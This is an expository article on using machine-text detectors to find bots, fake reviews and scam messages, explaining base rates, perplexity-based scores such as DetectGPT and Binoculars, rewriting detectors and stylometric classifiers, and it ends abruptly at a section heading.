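# Using machine-text detectors to find bots, fake reviews and scam messages, with and without labelled data

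## Machine-written, automated and fraudulent are three different properties

A machine-text detector scores how likely it is that a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, wrote a passage. Social media platforms, security firms and academic researchers use these scores to look for automated accounts, fake product reviews and scam messages. They rarely know where the text came from. A platform may have the account name and time for each of millions of posts, but no record of whether a person typed the text, pasted it from a chatbot or set up a program to post it.

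The same machine-text scores can be interpreted as signs of people using a writing aid or as signs of bots. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) scored 995,629 public LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors with EditLens, a model that estimates how heavily AI has generated or edited a text. The study treated the authors as people with a writing aid, and found that an author's posts attract about 1.5% more comments and reactions for every 0.1 increase in the score, which runs from 0 to 1. An investigator looking for bots could run EditLens on the same posts, get the same scores, and treat the highest-scoring posts as suspect. The investigator would need other evidence about the accounts to tell whether they were bots or people using AI to write.

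### The properties and the cases that separate them

Text is machine-written if a language model produced most of its wording, whoever posted it and for whatever purpose. An account is automated, or a bot, if software at least partly controls its posting. A message or review is fraudulent if it is meant to deceive someone for gain, for instance about who is speaking or whether the reviewer ever bought the product. Consumer law has its own definition of a fake review.

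Sometimes all three properties occur together. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts and replies. The accounts followed one another, posted selfies copied from other sites, and promoted three websites with pop-ups urging visitors to install suspicious software. Most people who run a detector over a platform probably have accounts like these in mind.

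A text can have one of these properties without the others. If someone asks a chatbot for a post about last night's match and pastes the answer into her own account, the post is machine-written but the account is not automated. A weather bot that fills in "Tomorrow in Leeds: rain, 12 degrees" from a fixed template is fully automated, but no language model wrote its text. If an honest customer asks a model to polish her review of a kettle and it rewrites most of the sentences, the review is machine-written but not fraudulent, because she owns the kettle and the opinion is hers. A man who is paid to type out five-star reviews of hotels he has never visited is committing fraud, but even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not flag his reviews, because he wrote them himself.

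The kettle review also shows that "machine-written" is a matter of degree. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) places writing tools on a spectrum from spell checkers to systems that generate whole articles. For some tools in between, it is unclear whether the person or the model is the assistant.

It can also be unclear whether an account counts as automated. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that "bot" has no clear definition. It lists the "cyborg" as one variety, an account that a person runs some of the time and software runs the rest. *Exploring social bots* (2024) adds that it is hard to say how automated a person's account must be before it becomes a bot.

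Even on a site built for bots, it is hard to tell which posts are automated. Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a forum only for AI agents, which are language models set up to browse and post by themselves. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), each agent's human creator determines its topics and style. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how often people intervened more directly. The agents' software wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so evenly spaced posts suggest software running alone and erratic gaps suggest a person prompting. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% had regular timing and 54.8% had clearly irregular timing. Timing is indirect evidence, since an unreliable server could also produce gaps. However, the irregular accounts returned first after a 44-hour shutdown that forced every operator to log in again, which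 is consistent with human involvement. Li also checked the text for crude markers such as promotional phrases, but these had no significant association with timing and so did not help show which accounts people were prompting.

Automation does not imply bad intent either. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) describes automated accounts that help to edit Wikipedia and others that serve journalism and activism. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) sorts bots by intent and, separately, by how closely they imitate people, and observes that helpful accounts can be at least as social as harmful ones. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) stresses that writing with a model is not a problem in itself and can help people who are not fluent in the language of a discussion. The paper's concern is astroturfing, the faking of mass support for a policy or product,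 in which each post may express an ordinary opinion and the deception is about how many people hold it.

### The inference from a score to fraud

Anyone who uses a detector to find fraud makes three inferences, usually without stating them. They infer from a high score that the text is machine-written, from machine-written text that the account is automated, and from either machine-written text or an automated account that somebody is committing fraud.

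Detectors can misclassify human writing as machine-written when a language model could easily have produced the same text. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) tested its detector, Binoculars, on eleven famous human texts. Binoculars classifies text scoring below 0.901 as machine-written, and the US Constitution scored 0.76. The "I have a dream" speech and a passage from *Cosmos* also fell below the threshold. Such texts recur so often in training data that models have largely memorised them. Very short messages can also be misclassified, for more mundane reasons. Yang and Menczer found that "thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60 out of 100 on a classifier that OpenAI released in 2023, where higher scores indicate machine text.

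Machine-written text does not prove that an account is automated, because a person may have pasted it in. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT used when refusing requests and about as clear a sign of machine-written text as there is. They found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, checked 100 of the accounts by hand, and judged that 76% were likely humans posting or retweeting ChatGPT's output. The figure should not be generalised very far, because in the months after ChatGPT's release many people would have used the phrase simply to talk about the chatbot.

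Some bot detectors nonetheless rely on this link. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that bots driven by language models post machine-written tweets. It scores every tweet of an account with two text detectors, then combines the mean, spread and other summaries of the scores with other evidence about the account. The hypothesis is plausible, but inferring that an account is a bot from its machine-written tweets also requires assuming that human accounts seldom post such text. That assumption looks weaker every year. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that AI generates more than 40% of long posts on LinkedIn.

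The last step, inferring fraud, fails whenever the bot is useful, like the weather bot, or the writer is honest, like the kettle customer. The man with the hotel reviews is a different problem, because the chain of inference never applies to him.

### Word probabilities and error rates

Developers train language models to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), as *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes. Given the words "the kettle boils in two", a model might assign a probability of 0.8 to "minutes", 0.02 to "seconds", and tiny amounts to the tens of thousands of other tokens in its vocabulary, for a total of 1. To write, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. A detector runs a model over a finished text and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually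 came next. Machine-written text tends to contain fewer improbable tokens, and detectors combine the probabilities in various ways into a score. The model used for scoring is usually not the generator (the model that wrote the text), since nobody knows which model that was.

A detector flags a text when its score passes a set value, called the threshold. It can make two kinds of error, flagging a human-written text or missing a machine-written one. The measures of a detector's performance are easiest to define with a table of invented counts. Suppose that a site holds 10,000 reviews, of which 1,000 are machine-written.

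| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine-written | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Human-written | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags, here 450 of 9,000, or 5%. These rates are realistic for a good detector on easy material. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its detector caught 79.6% of unedited machine-written texts at a false-positive rate of 5%, averaged over three benchmarks. The base rate is the true share of machine-written texts in the collection, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine-written, here 800 of 1,250, or 64%. With the same detector, precision falls as the base rate falls.

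A detector's precision depends on what it is being used to find. Suppose one in four of the machine-written reviews on this site were fake, and the detector caught them at the same rate as other machine-written reviews. Then 200 of the 1,250 flagged reviews would be machine-written fakes, so the detector's precision for finding such fakes would be 16%.

A detector's false-positive rate depends on its threshold and the kind of text it is used on. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, set a Binoculars threshold to flag 5% of human-written passages of 200 tokens. The same threshold flagged 29.4% of human-written passages of 10 tokens, about the length of a short reply.

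The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human-written one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give human-written texts the higher scores. Binoculars had an AUC of 0.46 on one of the benchmarks that Tang and colleagues used.

A detector with a high AUC can still miss nearly all machine-written text when few false positives are allowed. Hans and colleagues tried various pairs of scoring models, and one pair with an AUC of 0.997 caught only 0.32% of machine-written texts when the threshold allowed one false positive in 10,000 human-written texts. A platform that wants to act against individual accounts may need a threshold that strict.

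The measures also depend on how "machine-written" was defined when the test data was labelled. Janga and Zhan use "human" for text written without a model's help and "machine" for text sampled from a model, so the polished kettle review fits neither class. Tang and colleagues did include human drafts that AI had edited and AI drafts that a person or a tool had made to sound human. Their detector's headline AUC of 0.89 comes from grouping the texts by who wrote the draft. When they grouped the same texts, with the same scores, by whose style the final version had, the AUC fell to 0.66, so the detector is much weaker if the final wording is what counts.

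### What "without labelled data" can mean

Labelled data are texts or accounts of known origin. Researchers and companies often advertise detectors as working without labelled data, which can mean that there are none to train on, none to set the threshold with, or none to check the results against.

A trained detector is a classifier that its developers fit to examples of human-written and machine-written text. A training-free or "zero-shot" detector instead computes a statistic from a ready-made language model, but its developers usually still need labelled texts for other steps, such as choosing the score threshold that separates human from machine text. Binoculars is zero-shot in the sense that Hans and colleagues gave it no training examples from the generators it was meant to detect, but they chose its threshold by maximising accuracy on collections with equal numbers of human and machine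 texts. Özdaş and Osmanoğlu (2026), in *DWT-Fusion*, call their detector training-free, but they set aside 30% of each labelled benchmark to choose the threshold and to decide whether a high or a low score should count as machine-written. For the largest benchmark, which has 436,606 texts, this is roughly 131,000 labelled examples.

A detector's accuracy depends partly on its threshold. Dawkins and colleagues tested Binoculars on an equal mix of human tweets and tweets that GPT-4o had written from a short description of a topic. It classified 65.0% correctly with a threshold tuned on similar labelled tweets, but only 56.9% with the default threshold, where guessing gives 50%. Some published comparisons use even more favourable thresholds. *READER* (2026), for example, gives each rival detector the threshold that maximises its accuracy on the test set, and acknowledges that nobody could do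 this in practice.

Researchers can set a threshold without labelled data. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) ranks comments by a detector's estimate that a human wrote them and, for ease of exposition, calls those below the 30th percentile "LLM-assisted". But this method labels about 30% of the comments whether the true share is 5% or 60%.

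A less arbitrary method needs labels for human text only. Janga and Zhan set their thresholds this way, and human text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is fairly easy to find. But the sample has to be large. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors on Kazakh, a threshold set with 391 human texts was meant to flag 1% of human texts, but its true rate was anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. Human text also can't be used to measure how much machine-written text the detector misses.

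Checking the result is the hardest part to do without labels. Dawkins and colleagues point out that collecting genuine machine-written posts from a live site requires telling them apart from human ones, which is the very task the detector is meant to perform. Old text offers a partial check. Wu and colleagues compared recent LinkedIn posts they had collected with posts from 2012 to 2022 and found that the recent ones scored 0.91 standard deviations higher on average. This is good evidence that the collection had changed, but it is little help in judging any single post.

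Checking accounts by hand does not reliably show whether a language model wrote their posts either. Yang and Menczer averaged the OpenAI classifier's scores for each account and tuned a threshold on a set made up of equal numbers of humans and bots from the botnet they studied. When they applied this threshold to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, 815 were flagged. They then inspected the profiles, timelines and followers of the 250 highest-scoring accounts. Only a few looked suspicious, and even for those they could not say definitely that a language model had written the posts.

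## Scores computed from a language model's word probabilities

Most training-free detectors turn the scoring model's word probabilities into a single score, and they differ mainly in the formula they use. (Models work with tokens, but the examples here treat each word as one token.) Most of the well-known methods date from 2019 to 2024 and were tested on text from models that are now several generations old, so their reported accuracy figures are out of date. The formulas are still used inside newer detectors and as baselines for evaluating them.

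### Average log-likelihood and word rank

The simplest score is the average log-likelihood:

$$\mathrm{LL} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $L$ is the number of words and $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of the $i$-th word given the earlier ones. The probability of a whole text is the product of its word probabilities, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, and the closer the average log probability, $\mathrm{LL}$, is to zero, the more predictable the text. Many papers instead report perplexity, $\exp(-\mathrm{LL})$. A perplexity of 10 means the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely words.

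For the review "It boils water quickly", a scoring model might give "boils" a probability of 0.5 after "It", "water" 0.8 after "It boils", and "quickly" 0.6 after "It boils water". The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.693, −0.223 and −0.511. Their average is −0.476, which gives a perplexity of 1.6. If the last word were "angrily", with a probability of 0.1, the average would be −1.073 and the perplexity 2.9.

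Machine-written text should have a higher log-likelihood than human text because text generators mostly pick words near the top of the model's list of possible next words, ranked by probability, which keeps the text fluent. A person picks words to say something in particular, and the right word may be far down the list. The scoring model is usually not the generator, but models trained on similar text tend to produce similar lists.

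*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) uses each word's rank among the model's predictions as well as its probability. It colours a word green if it is in the top 10, yellow if it is in the top 100, red if it is in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. Words outside the top 100 appeared 2.41 times as often in human articles as in generated ones, which came mostly from GPT-2, an early model. In a study of 35 students, accuracy at telling real text from generated text was 54% without the colours and 72% with them. In a small test, the shares of words in the four colour bands separated the two kinds of text with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the average probability.

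Later detectors average the logarithm of each word's rank. This counts a drop from 1st to 10th place as much as a drop from 1,000th to 10,000th, so a few very rare words do not dominate the average. Another score, LRR, is the ratio of the log-likelihood to the log-rank.

All of these scores depend on how predictable the subject is as well as how predictable the writer is. The wording of a returns policy is easy to predict whoever writes it, while a machine-written story about a lighthouse keeper's tax return is hard to predict because the unusual subject came from somebody's prompt. The next methods try to correct for this by comparing the text with alternatives that could have appeared in its place.

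### DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared a text with slightly altered versions of itself:

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left[\log p(\tilde{x})\right]$$

The second term is the average log-probability of the altered versions, $\tilde{x}$. To make each version, the detector hides random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, and a second model, T5, fills the gaps. The detector does this about 100 times and scores every version. If the generator picked its words because they were probable, the original should be near a local peak in probability, and most changes should make it less probable. A person's text need not be near such a peak, so changes may raise or lower its probability. Dividing $d$ by the standard deviation of the altered versions' log-probabilities made the detector slightly more accurate.

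DetectGPT worked well when the scoring model was also the generator. On news articles from five generators, its average AUC was 0.97, against 0.83 for log-likelihood and 0.87 for log-rank. Investigators at platforms don't know the generator, so they can't count on this. When *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) scored ChatGPT's text with a small public model, DetectGPT did worse than the simpler log-likelihood, with an average AUC of 0.82 against 0.94. On GPT-4's text the figures were 0.62 and 0.82.

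DetectGPT is also slow, because the model has to score every altered version from the beginning. Bao and colleagues left the text as it was and compared each word with the other words that the model might have put in the same place. Their score is

$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is the expected log-probability if somebody redrew every word at random from the model's predictions, and $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that log-probability. Each redraw keeps the original preceding words, so the mean and the variance are sums over positions and one pass through the model is enough. In one comparison this took about 4 minutes where DetectGPT took 22 hours.

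The kettle review shows the calculation. Suppose that the model allows only three words at each position.

| Words so far | Possible next words | Log-probability of the word used | Expected log-probability | Variance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| It | boils 0.5, heats 0.3, leaks 0.2 | −0.69 | −1.03 | 0.13 |
| It boils | water 0.8, milk 0.1, eggs 0.1 | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.69 |
| It boils water | quickly 0.6, slowly 0.3, angrily 0.1 | −0.51 | −0.90 | 0.32 |
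| Total | | −1.43 | −2.57 | 1.14 |

In the first row, the expected value is 0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.3 × log 0.3 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −1.03. The variance is the average squared distance from that value, weighted by the same probabilities. The standard deviation for the whole text is the square root of 1.14, or 1.07, and the score is (−1.43 + 2.57) / 1.07 = 1.07. With "angrily" at the end, the total log-probability falls to −3.22 and the score falls to −0.61, while the expected value and variance stay the same because the alternatives at each position have not changed.

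Bao and colleagues found that machine-written news passages typically scored about 3 and human ones about 0. The score's AUC was 0.96 for ChatGPT's text and 0.91 for GPT-4's, again with small public models computing the scores.

Under the formula, a generator that chose words in exact proportion to the scoring model's probabilities would score 0 on average, the same as the human passages. Machine text scores higher only because generators pick likely words more often than those probabilities imply. Some of this comes from settings that exclude unlikely words. Bao and colleagues suspected that training chatbots to follow instructions and please human raters also pushes them towards high-probability words. Both the settings and the training can differ between generators.

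The calculation also needs a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and a commercial model may return only the top few. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing probabilities. In one of its examples, the most likely words after "President" are "Joe" at 0.37, "Biden" at 0.24 and "Donald" at 0.11. If only these three were available, the method would have to spread the remaining 0.28 over all other words.

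### Binoculars and the missing prompt

Binoculars, which the first section used as its main example, also compares the observed word probabilities with expected ones. It divides where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts, and it takes the expectation from a second model:

$$B = \frac{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \log p_P(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \sum_v p_O(v \mid x_{<i})\,\log p_P(v \mid x_{<i})}$$

The numerator is the log-perplexity of the text under one model, $P$. The denominator is the cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable the predictions of another model, $O$, are under $P$ at the same positions, averaged over every word $v$ in the vocabulary. Hans and colleagues used Falcon-7B as $O$ and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, as $P$. A low ratio means the words are no more surprising than a similar model's choices, which suggests machine text.

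Suppose $P$ gives "quickly", "slowly" and "angrily" the probabilities in the table for the last word of the kettle review, and $O$ gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The denominator for this position is 1.08. "Quickly" has a numerator of 0.51 and a ratio of 0.47, and "angrily" has a numerator of 2.30 and a ratio of 2.14. The full score is the average numerator over the whole text divided by the average denominator.

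Binoculars uses a ratio because the detector doesn't have the prompt. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for "a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist". The resulting text, about Dr. Capy Cosmos and his black holes, is unsurprising given that prompt. Without the prompt, its log-perplexity was 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine writing, so a detector that used perplexity alone would have classified it as human. But the second model's predictions are also uncertain in such a strange context, which makes the denominator large. The Binoculars score was 0.73, below the 0.901 threshold, so the text was classified as machine-written.

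Division corrects only for uncertainty that appears in the models' predictions. If both models confidently predict one word but the text contains a different one because of the prompt, the numerator rises while the denominator stays small, and the text looks more human than it should.

In 2024, Binoculars caught more than 90% of news articles, stories and student essays written by ChatGPT, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. When a model was told to write like a pirate, the detection rate fell by only about one percentage point. *Robust LLM-Generated Text Detection through Matched Conditional-Response Probing* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested older detectors on several kinds of text from five generators, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both had AUCs above 0.99 on essays, but their AUCs on Yelp reviews were 0.78 and 0.72, respectively. Results on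 essays therefore don't reliably predict how well a detector will work on a review site.

### Why short messages are hard

Most posts, reviews and scam messages are much shorter than the articles and essays on which researchers usually test detectors. Each word's log-probability is noisy evidence about who wrote the text, and averaging reduces the noise. The standard deviation of an average over $L$ words is roughly $s/\sqrt{L}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation for one word. The formula would be exact if the words were independent.

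Suppose that $s$ is 2 and that the average log-likelihood per word is −2.4 for machine-written text and −2.8 for human text, a gap of 0.4. If the averages follow bell curves, a detector that uses log-likelihood would perform as follows.

| Length | Noise in the average | Gap divided by noise | AUC | Machine texts caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 words | 2/√20 = 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 23% |
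| 500 words | 2/√500 = 0.09 | 4.5 | 0.999 | 99.8% |

The longer text has 25 times as many words and a fifth of the noise. Changing the threshold can't fix the 20-word case, because catching more machine texts that way also produces more false positives.

The AUC in the 500-word row is too high, because texts also differ in subject and style, and that variation doesn't shrink with length. If its standard deviation is 0.2 in the example, the AUC falls from 0.999 to 0.90 for 500 words, but only from 0.74 to 0.72 for 20 words. So corrections like those in Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which try to remove the effect of the subject, can help much more on long texts than on short ones.

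A threshold chosen on long texts can misclassify short ones, and the type of error depends on the score. Plain averages vary more as texts get shorter, so more human texts cross a fixed threshold. Binoculars behaves similarly, which fits Janga and Zhan's finding that its false-positive rate rose sharply on very short passages. Fast-DetectGPT's score adjusts for the number of words, so its noise stays about the same, but machine texts score lower as they get shorter. "It boils water quickly" uses the most likely word at every position, so its score of 1.07 is the highest possible with those three sets of predictions. A text eight times as long with the same pattern of probabilities would score 1.07 × √8, or about 3.0, so a threshold of 2 would detect it but could never detect the shorter text.

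*Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (Luo, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for real short texts, scoring single sentences in documents that were partly human-written and partly machine-written. Log-likelihood had an AUC of 0.91 in one collection, with about 20 words per sentence, and 0.80 in another, with about 15. The second figure fell to 0.64 with a different scoring model. These figures compare sentences within the same document, which share much the same subject, so an investigator with unrelated messages has a harder task.

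One remedy is to pool several texts from the same account, which gives the detector more words to average. Pooling assumes that the same person or program wrote all the texts. The section on automated accounts covers the consequences of this assumption.

### Correcting or rewriting the text

Another family of detectors has a language model edit the text, then measures how much the text changed. Machine-written text should already be close to what a model would write, so it should need few edits. These detectors need no word probabilities, so they can use a commercial model that returns only text.

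*Learning to Rewrite* (2024) gives the similarity measure that RAIDAR, an early rewriting detector, used:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance between the text and its rewrite}}{\text{length of the longer of the two}}$$

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If a model changes "It boils water angrily" to "It boils water quickly", it replaces five of the 22 characters, counting spaces, so the similarity is 1 − 5/22, or 0.77. If it leaves "It boils water quickly" unchanged, the similarity is 1. RAIDAR fits a classifier to these similarities, so it needs labelled examples, and *Learning to Rewrite* found that the best cut-off often differs between kinds of text. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) has several models rewrite the text and names the one that changes it least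 as the likely generator. This assumes that a model edits its own writing even less than another model's.

GECScore, the detector in *Who Wrote This?* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), has a model make a narrower edit, correcting only the grammar, and then compares the corrected text with the original by the two-word sequences they share. Human texts typically needed 10 to 30 edits and machine-written ones 0 to 10. On news articles and stories of at least 300 words from five generators, GECScore had an average AUC of 0.986. A small model built only for grammar correction did nearly as well as GPT-4o mini, which suggests that the method relies mainly on real differences in grammar rather than on a chatbot's tendency to favour chatbot prose.

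This may not carry over to bots and reviews, for several reasons. The method handles fragments poorly because the corrector completes them, and fragments are common in posts. On texts of around 100 words, the AUC of some versions of GECScore fell to about 0.80. Wu, Zhan and colleagues also used labelled texts to choose their threshold. They acknowledge that somebody could add grammatical errors to machine text, but argue that this would hurt the writer's reputation. That may be true of a journalist, but someone running throwaway accounts has no reputation to protect, and a few typos would make the posts look more natural. Conversely, a person who runs her own review through a grammar checker removes the errors that the detector uses to identify human writing.

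### What newer methods add

The newer papers mostly extend the older scores. They use the variation in word probabilities as well as the average, reduce the effect of a few unusual words, or try to supply the missing prompt.

Luo and colleagues study SpecDetect, a detector that some of them proposed in 2025. People sometimes choose a word to which the scoring model gives a very low probability, so sharp dips in log-probability are more common in human text than in machine text. SpecDetect treats the sequence of log-probabilities as a signal, subtracts its average, and applies a Fourier transform, which splits it into waves of different frequencies. Human text should have more energy in these waves.

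The Fourier transform turns out to be dispensable. By a standard identity, which Luo and colleagues use in their own proof, the energy equals the number of words times the variance of the log-probabilities. They then explain the variance with a formula:

$$\sigma^2 = (1-\gamma)\,\sigma^2_{\text{head}} + \gamma\,\sigma^2_{\text{tail}} + \gamma(1-\gamma)(\mu_{\text{tail}}-\mu_{\text{head}})^2$$

The "tail" is the set of words that the scoring model considers unlikely, the "head" is the rest, and $\gamma$ is the share of the text's words that come from the tail. The last term measures the jumps between head and tail. Suppose tail words average 4 units below head words and make up 12% of a human text and 6% of a machine-written one. The last term is then 1.69 for the human text and 0.90 for the machine-written one.

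The energy is the variance multiplied by the number of words, so it grows with length even when the variance stays the same. A 20-word human reply with a variance of 4 has an energy of 80, and a 100-word machine-written post with a variance of 3 has an energy of 300. SpecDetect would rank the human reply as more machine-like. The problem doesn't arise in the main experiments, because Luo and colleagues matched the lengths of human and machine texts, but messages on a real site vary in length.

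Even at matched lengths, SpecDetect was weak on 30-word texts and improved steeply up to 150 words, since short texts may contain no rare words. On the single sentences of about 20 words, it had an AUC of 0.84, against 0.91 for log-likelihood. The new signal is also not very different from the old one. In an analysis of how a group of detectors' scores varied together on stories, a single common factor accounted for 84.2% of the variation, and the factor that set SpecDetect apart accounted for 8.8%.

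SpecDetect's advantage appears when a machine has written a long unbroken stretch. Luo and colleagues compared human texts with versions of the same texts after various kinds of AI editing, and counted how often a detector gave the edited version the more machine-like score. Guessing would give 50%. When GPT-4 had kept the first third of a text and written the rest, SpecDetect was right 81% of the time and log-likelihood 65%. When GPT-4 had only polished individual words, SpecDetect fell to 53% and log-likelihood stayed at 65%. When GPT-4 had rewritten the whole text, every detector they tried was right less than half the time. Adding the two detectors' standardised scores usually gave an accuracy between theirs.

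*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) deals with machine text that somebody has partly edited. For example, if a 20-word machine-written message has an average log-probability of −2 per word, replacing one word with slang that scores −15 lowers the average to −2.65, which may be enough to make the message pass as human. The paper limits this effect by clipping, which raises any word score below a chosen floor to the floor. With a floor of −6, the average for the edited message is −2.2.

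When 20% of each machine-written text was replaced with human text, clipping improved the average detection rate of all seven detectors tested, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Binoculars' detection rate rose by 27 percentage points when the replaced passages were scattered at random. On RAID, a benchmark with many kinds of disguise, clipping raised the rank detector's detection rate by 30 points on texts with altered capitalisation, and LRR's by 10 points on paraphrased texts. Both RAID gains came from clipping tailored to the type of disguise, which an investigator would rarely know in advance. Clipping also discards some real evidence of human authorship, and in a short message one strange word may be the only such evidence.

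The same paper proves, in a mathematical model, a limit on how well any detector can identify edited machine text. The limit depends on how closely the generator resembles some human writer. If the generator is never more than 1.25 times as likely as a particular writer to choose any given word, then replacing 20% of the words (1 − 1/1.25) can make its text indistinguishable from that writer's, however long the text is. With fewer replacements, some detector will succeed given enough text, but building the detector used in the proof requires knowing how people write and what fraction of the words were replaced.

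The missing prompt is the target of Hao and colleagues. Their method, MCRP, has a model write a title for the text, then scores the text twice, with and without the title in front of it. For each word it computes

$$S_i = \log p(x_i \mid \text{title}, x_{<i}) - \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

which is how much the title helps to predict that word. Where Binoculars estimates how surprising a text would be without its prompt, MCRP supplies a stand-in for the prompt. The expectation is that machine text, often an expansion of a short instruction, responds to the title differently from human text. The method also measures how well the text predicts the title, and how much attention the model pays to the title while processing each word.

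MCRP did far better than the training-free detectors. Its AUC was 0.99 on Yelp reviews. On texts that a model had rewritten, polished or expanded, it averaged 0.96, against 0.68 for Binoculars and 0.65 for Fast-DetectGPT. But MCRP is a trained detector. Its language model stays fixed, and Hao and colleagues fitted the classifier in its last step to labelled examples, which in the main tests came from the same collections as the test texts. When they trained it on Chinese legal text and tested it on four other languages, its average F1 score, which combines precision with the true-positive rate, was 78. It was 96 in the multilingual test where it had training examples from each language.

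*Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes* (2026) calls the coverage of training-free methods "broad but fragile". As a compromise, it proposes that the investigator collect a few human texts from the site being investigated and generate the machine examples with any available model.

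## Stylistic features and classifiers trained on examples

Trained detectors learn from labelled examples instead of applying a fixed formula. Some use stylistic features, which are measurable properties of writing that researchers choose in advance. Others are language models retrained to sort text, which learn their own patterns, including some that have nothing to do with who wrote the text.

### What the features measure

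Many stylistic features come from authorship attribution, the study of who wrote a disputed text. Researchers often measure word variety with the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because words recur. Entropy, a related measure, is high when a text uses many words about equally often. People need function words, such as "the", "of" and "you", whatever the subject, so their counts reflect style without depending much on topic. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark for measures of style, counts 390 function words and 69 phrases such as "instead of".

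Sentence-length variation is the standard deviation of the number of words per sentence. Punctuation features count marks such as commas, brackets and exclamation marks. Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is to read, mostly from the length of its words and sentences. Grammatical features record the shares of pronouns, past-tense verbs and other categories. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) recommends interpreting the grammatical features together. For example, a text with few past-tense verbs and few third-person pronouns is probably just less narrative.

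### Two posts compared

The following invented posts have 30 words each. One imitates an annoyed customer:

> My kettle died again. That's the third this year!! I only wanted a cup of tea before the match and now I'm boiling water in a saucepan. I'm sick of it.

The other imitates a chatbot:

> This kettle combines elegant design with reliable performance. It boils water quickly, pours smoothly, and looks great in any kitchen. It is perfect for busy mornings and relaxing evenings alike.

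| Feature | Human-style post | Model-style post |
|---|---:|---:|
| Type-token ratio | 28/30 = 0.93 | 28/30 = 0.93 |
| Function words | 14/30 = 47% | 10/30 = 33% |
| Sentence-length variation | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| Commas | 0 | 2 |
| Letters or digits per word | 3.73 | 5.37 |

Word variety is the same in both, because 30 words leave little room for repetition. The other features differ, and a classifier has to turn the differences into one score. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, used logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability:

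$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which feature $i$ exceeds its average in the training set, and $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight. Training sets the weights so that the correct labels get high probabilities. Suppose $\beta_0$ is 0 and the other values are as follows.

| Feature | Average | Standard deviation | Weight | Human-style post | Model-style post |
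|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Type-token ratio | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Function words | 40% | 10 points | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sentence-length variation | 4.8 | 3.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.1 |
| Commas | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Letters or digits per word | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| Total ($z$) | | | | −2.2 | 3.2 |

The human-style post's sentence-length variation is (7.8 − 4.8) / 3 = 1 standard deviation above average, so with a weight of −1 it contributes −1.0 to the post's total. The totals correspond to probabilities of 10% for the human-style post and 96% for the model-style one.

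A small change in punctuation can shift these probabilities considerably. If the annoyed customer had put a full stop after "match", her sentence-length variation would fall to 3.7 and her probability would rise from 10% to 30%.

### Features that change direction

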